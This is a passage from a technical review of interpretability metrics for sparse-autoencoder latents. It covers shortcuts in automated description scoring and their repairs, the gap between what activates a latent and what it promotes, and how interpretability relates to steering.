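The fuzzing scores are balanced accuracies, for which guessing gives 0.5, and the simulation scores are correlations. The simulation rule works because OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most activating texts first. Chen chose that rule after seeing the data, which somewhat inflates its score. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code. If the marks on non-activating texts were instead in random places, the middle-token rule would score 0.880 and no longer be reliably ahead. The rule based on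 the number of marks doesn't depend on their positions.

Judges don't necessarily use a shortcut just because the data contains one. On the first 50 latents, three language models each had 16 items on which the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, and each followed the rule on only one or two of them. Scores on Heap and colleagues' control were near chance, which also suggests that the judge didn't rely on a shortcut. Their software came from the same source as one of the pipelines with a mark cue, so a judge that relied on the marks could have scored well on the control too.

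Chen also used Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, to test whether the middle-token cue changes the ranking of latents. For 49 latents, Jev's simulation scores on the stored texts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on ordinary text and 0.51 with the strength of the cue. The planned test therefore didn't show that the cue had distorted the ranking. The average score fell from 0.478 on the stored texts to 0.331 on ordinary text, but the ordinary texts were also longer and included a larger share of random ones.

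Chen proposes a repair for each shortcut:

- **Position:** Cut the texts at random points, so that the strongest activation can be anywhere. Chen built this test. The best rule based on a single position scored 0.015, while Jev scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones.
- **Marks:** Give each non-activating text the marks of a randomly chosen activating one. Chen derived this repair but didn't build it.
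- **Order of texts:** Report the correlation within texts separately from the correlation between them. A rule that predicts one value for a whole text gets no credit for the first part.

The repair for marks rests on a simple limit. Let $\text{TV}$ be the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that any set of mark patterns can have between activating and non-activating texts. The balanced accuracy of a rule that reads only the marks is then at most

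$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\text{TV})$$

If the marks follow the same distribution in both groups, $\text{TV}$ is 0 and no such rule can beat 0.5.

Shuffled descriptions are easy to add to any description test. Shuffling keeps the latents and texts the same and removes only the link between each latent and its description. A random network with token detectors should still pass this test, so researchers need to compare against both shuffled descriptions and a random network.

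### What activates a unit and what it changes

The second demand concerns the other end of the unit. An SAE's decoder adds $z_k d_k$ to the reconstruction, where $z_k$ is the value of latent $k$ and $d_k$ is its direction. If $u_v$ is the vector that the language model uses to score the next token $v$, the latent's direct effect on that score, ignoring the layers in between, is

$$z_k\,(d_k \cdot u_v)$$

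A metric that compares activations with concept labels uses only the activation $z_k$ from each latent. Setting the latent's decoder vector $d_k$ to zero would therefore remove its effect on the output without changing its score. Setting all of an image channel's outgoing weights to zero would do the same. IoU, AUiC, correlation and the label-free scores therefore can't guarantee that a high-scoring channel influences the output.

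The concept that activates a latent often differs from the concept it promotes in the output. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a latent that is active on words about cats but makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely. They used a language-model agent to describe what activates each of 250 latents from Gemma-2-2B and what each promotes, and obtained reliable descriptions of both for 215. For 29.3% of these, the two concepts were the same. For 63.7%, they were different but related, as with a latent that is active on "tourism" and promotes names such as Malibu and Kauai. The remaining 7.0% had no established connection between the two, as with a latent that is active on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

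The combined figure of 70.7% overstates the mismatch. A language model helped to sort the pairs, the authors reviewed them, and the distinction between "same" and "related" is loose. Someone who knew only that the latent responds to tourism would not be badly surprised by an output related to Malibu. The 7.0% figure may be more relevant to a reader who wants to know whether an input label is seriously misleading about the output.

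### Scoring the effect on the output

Researchers can measure a unit's effect on the output by scaling its activation up or setting it to zero, which they call ablation, and then comparing the outputs with and without the change.

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues ablated units in image classifiers and found that a unit's selectivity for a class was a poor guide to how much the network's accuracy depended on it. This is early evidence against equating interpretability with importance, but their selectivity index, which is based on mean activity, can give poor detectors high scores. Overall accuracy can also hide a specialised unit's effect, because a unit that matters for only one of 1,000 equally common classes can change accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

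Newer scores measure whether the output changes in the way the description implies. Liu and colleagues amplify a latent and record which tokens become more or less likely. Their output score is the share of the total increase that falls on tokens matching the description, minus a penalty for matching tokens that became less likely. Suppose amplification raises the token scores of "cute", "lovely" and "table" by 3, 2 and 1, and lowers that of "fierce" by 1. The description "affectionate words" gets 5/6, or 0.83. A broader description that also covers "fierce" gets (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

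In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) measured faithfulness, which is how strongly a unit pushes the output in the direction its description implies. They tested transcoders, which resemble SAEs but are trained to reproduce a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. Faithfulness was low across layers and description methods, including the baselines. They attribute this to redundancy, since other parts of the model can compensate for a change in one unit. They suggest intervening on groups of units, as Losch and colleagues did when they switched off all the building-related channels at once. A low score for a single unit can therefore mean that the unit is unused, that other parts of the model compensate for it, or that its description is wrong.

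### Interpretability and steering

Researchers can use a unit's effect to steer a model, adding a latent's direction to the model's activations to push its text towards a concept. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity, and measured interpretability by detection accuracy.

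To score steering, they took 100 latents from each SAE and added each latent's direction while the model answered instructions. A judge gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

The rank correlation between interpretability and steering, measured by Kendall's $\tau_b$, was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also the better one for steering in about 65% of pairs. The link was strongest for the sparsest SAEs and disappeared for the densest:

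| SAEs compared | $\tau_b$ |
|---|---|
| All 90 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.22 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 |
| About 50 active latents per token | 0.54 |
| About 160 | 0.18 |
| About 520 | −0.22 |
| About 820 | −0.05 |

Each sparsity level has only 15 SAEs, and the negative values are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The average over the six levels was 0.17, with an interval that includes zero, so differences in sparsity may account for part of the overall link. The comparison is also between whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the more interpretable latents within one SAE steer better.

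Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This roughly doubled the steering scores, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, which is still low on a scale that goes up to 2. Interpretability had almost no correlation with the percentage gain from selection ($\tau_b$ = −0.07), and they report this as the link with interpretability vanishing. But a larger percentage gain doesn't imply a higher steering score. An SAE that improves from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200%, while one that improves from 0.20 to 0.40 gains only 100% but steers better both before and after selection. The result therefore shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much selection helps, but not whether it predicts how well the selected latents steer.

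### One number or two

The natural objection to the second demand is that one number shouldn't measure both properties. A unit that scores 0.9 for its input and 0.1 for its output would have the same average as one that scores 0.5 for each, although the first is a good detector and the second is mediocre at both. The two properties also have different uses, since monitoring a model for signs of a concept requires knowing what activates a unit, while changing the model's behaviour requires knowing what the unit promotes. Liu and colleagues keep the two scores separate and add a third for how well a description explains the connection between a unit's input and output.

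This reply is persuasive for labelling single units but less complete for comparing training methods, because a method could raise a layer's average score by producing many clean detectors that the rest of the network never uses. Reporting the input score separately for units with and without a measurable effect on the output would reveal this without mixing the two scales.

Output-side scores aren't yet reliable enough to replace input-side scores. Wang and colleagues applied an existing filter that keeps latents with a strong, matching effect on the output, and it raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.13 to 0.23. Liu and colleagues tested the same kind of filter on 500 concept-latent pairs from the same model, and it did about 6% worse than no filter on a measure that averages steering scores over different numbers of retained latents. A filter that used descriptions of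 both the input and output sides did 23% better than no filter. The two studies chose and tested latents differently, which may explain the conflict, but it also means that the benefit of an output score depends on those choices.

A study of single units within one network would settle the second demand. Researchers would measure each unit's input score, then scale and ablate the unit, both alone and together with units that respond to the same things, on texts or images where its concept is present. They would compare units that are active equally often and equally strongly, since a stronger activation produces a larger effect whatever its meaning. If the input score predicted the effect on the concept well, a separate output score would add little. If the relation stayed weak even when researchers ablated whole groups, redundancy could no longer explain the weakness, which would show that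 the two scores measure different things.
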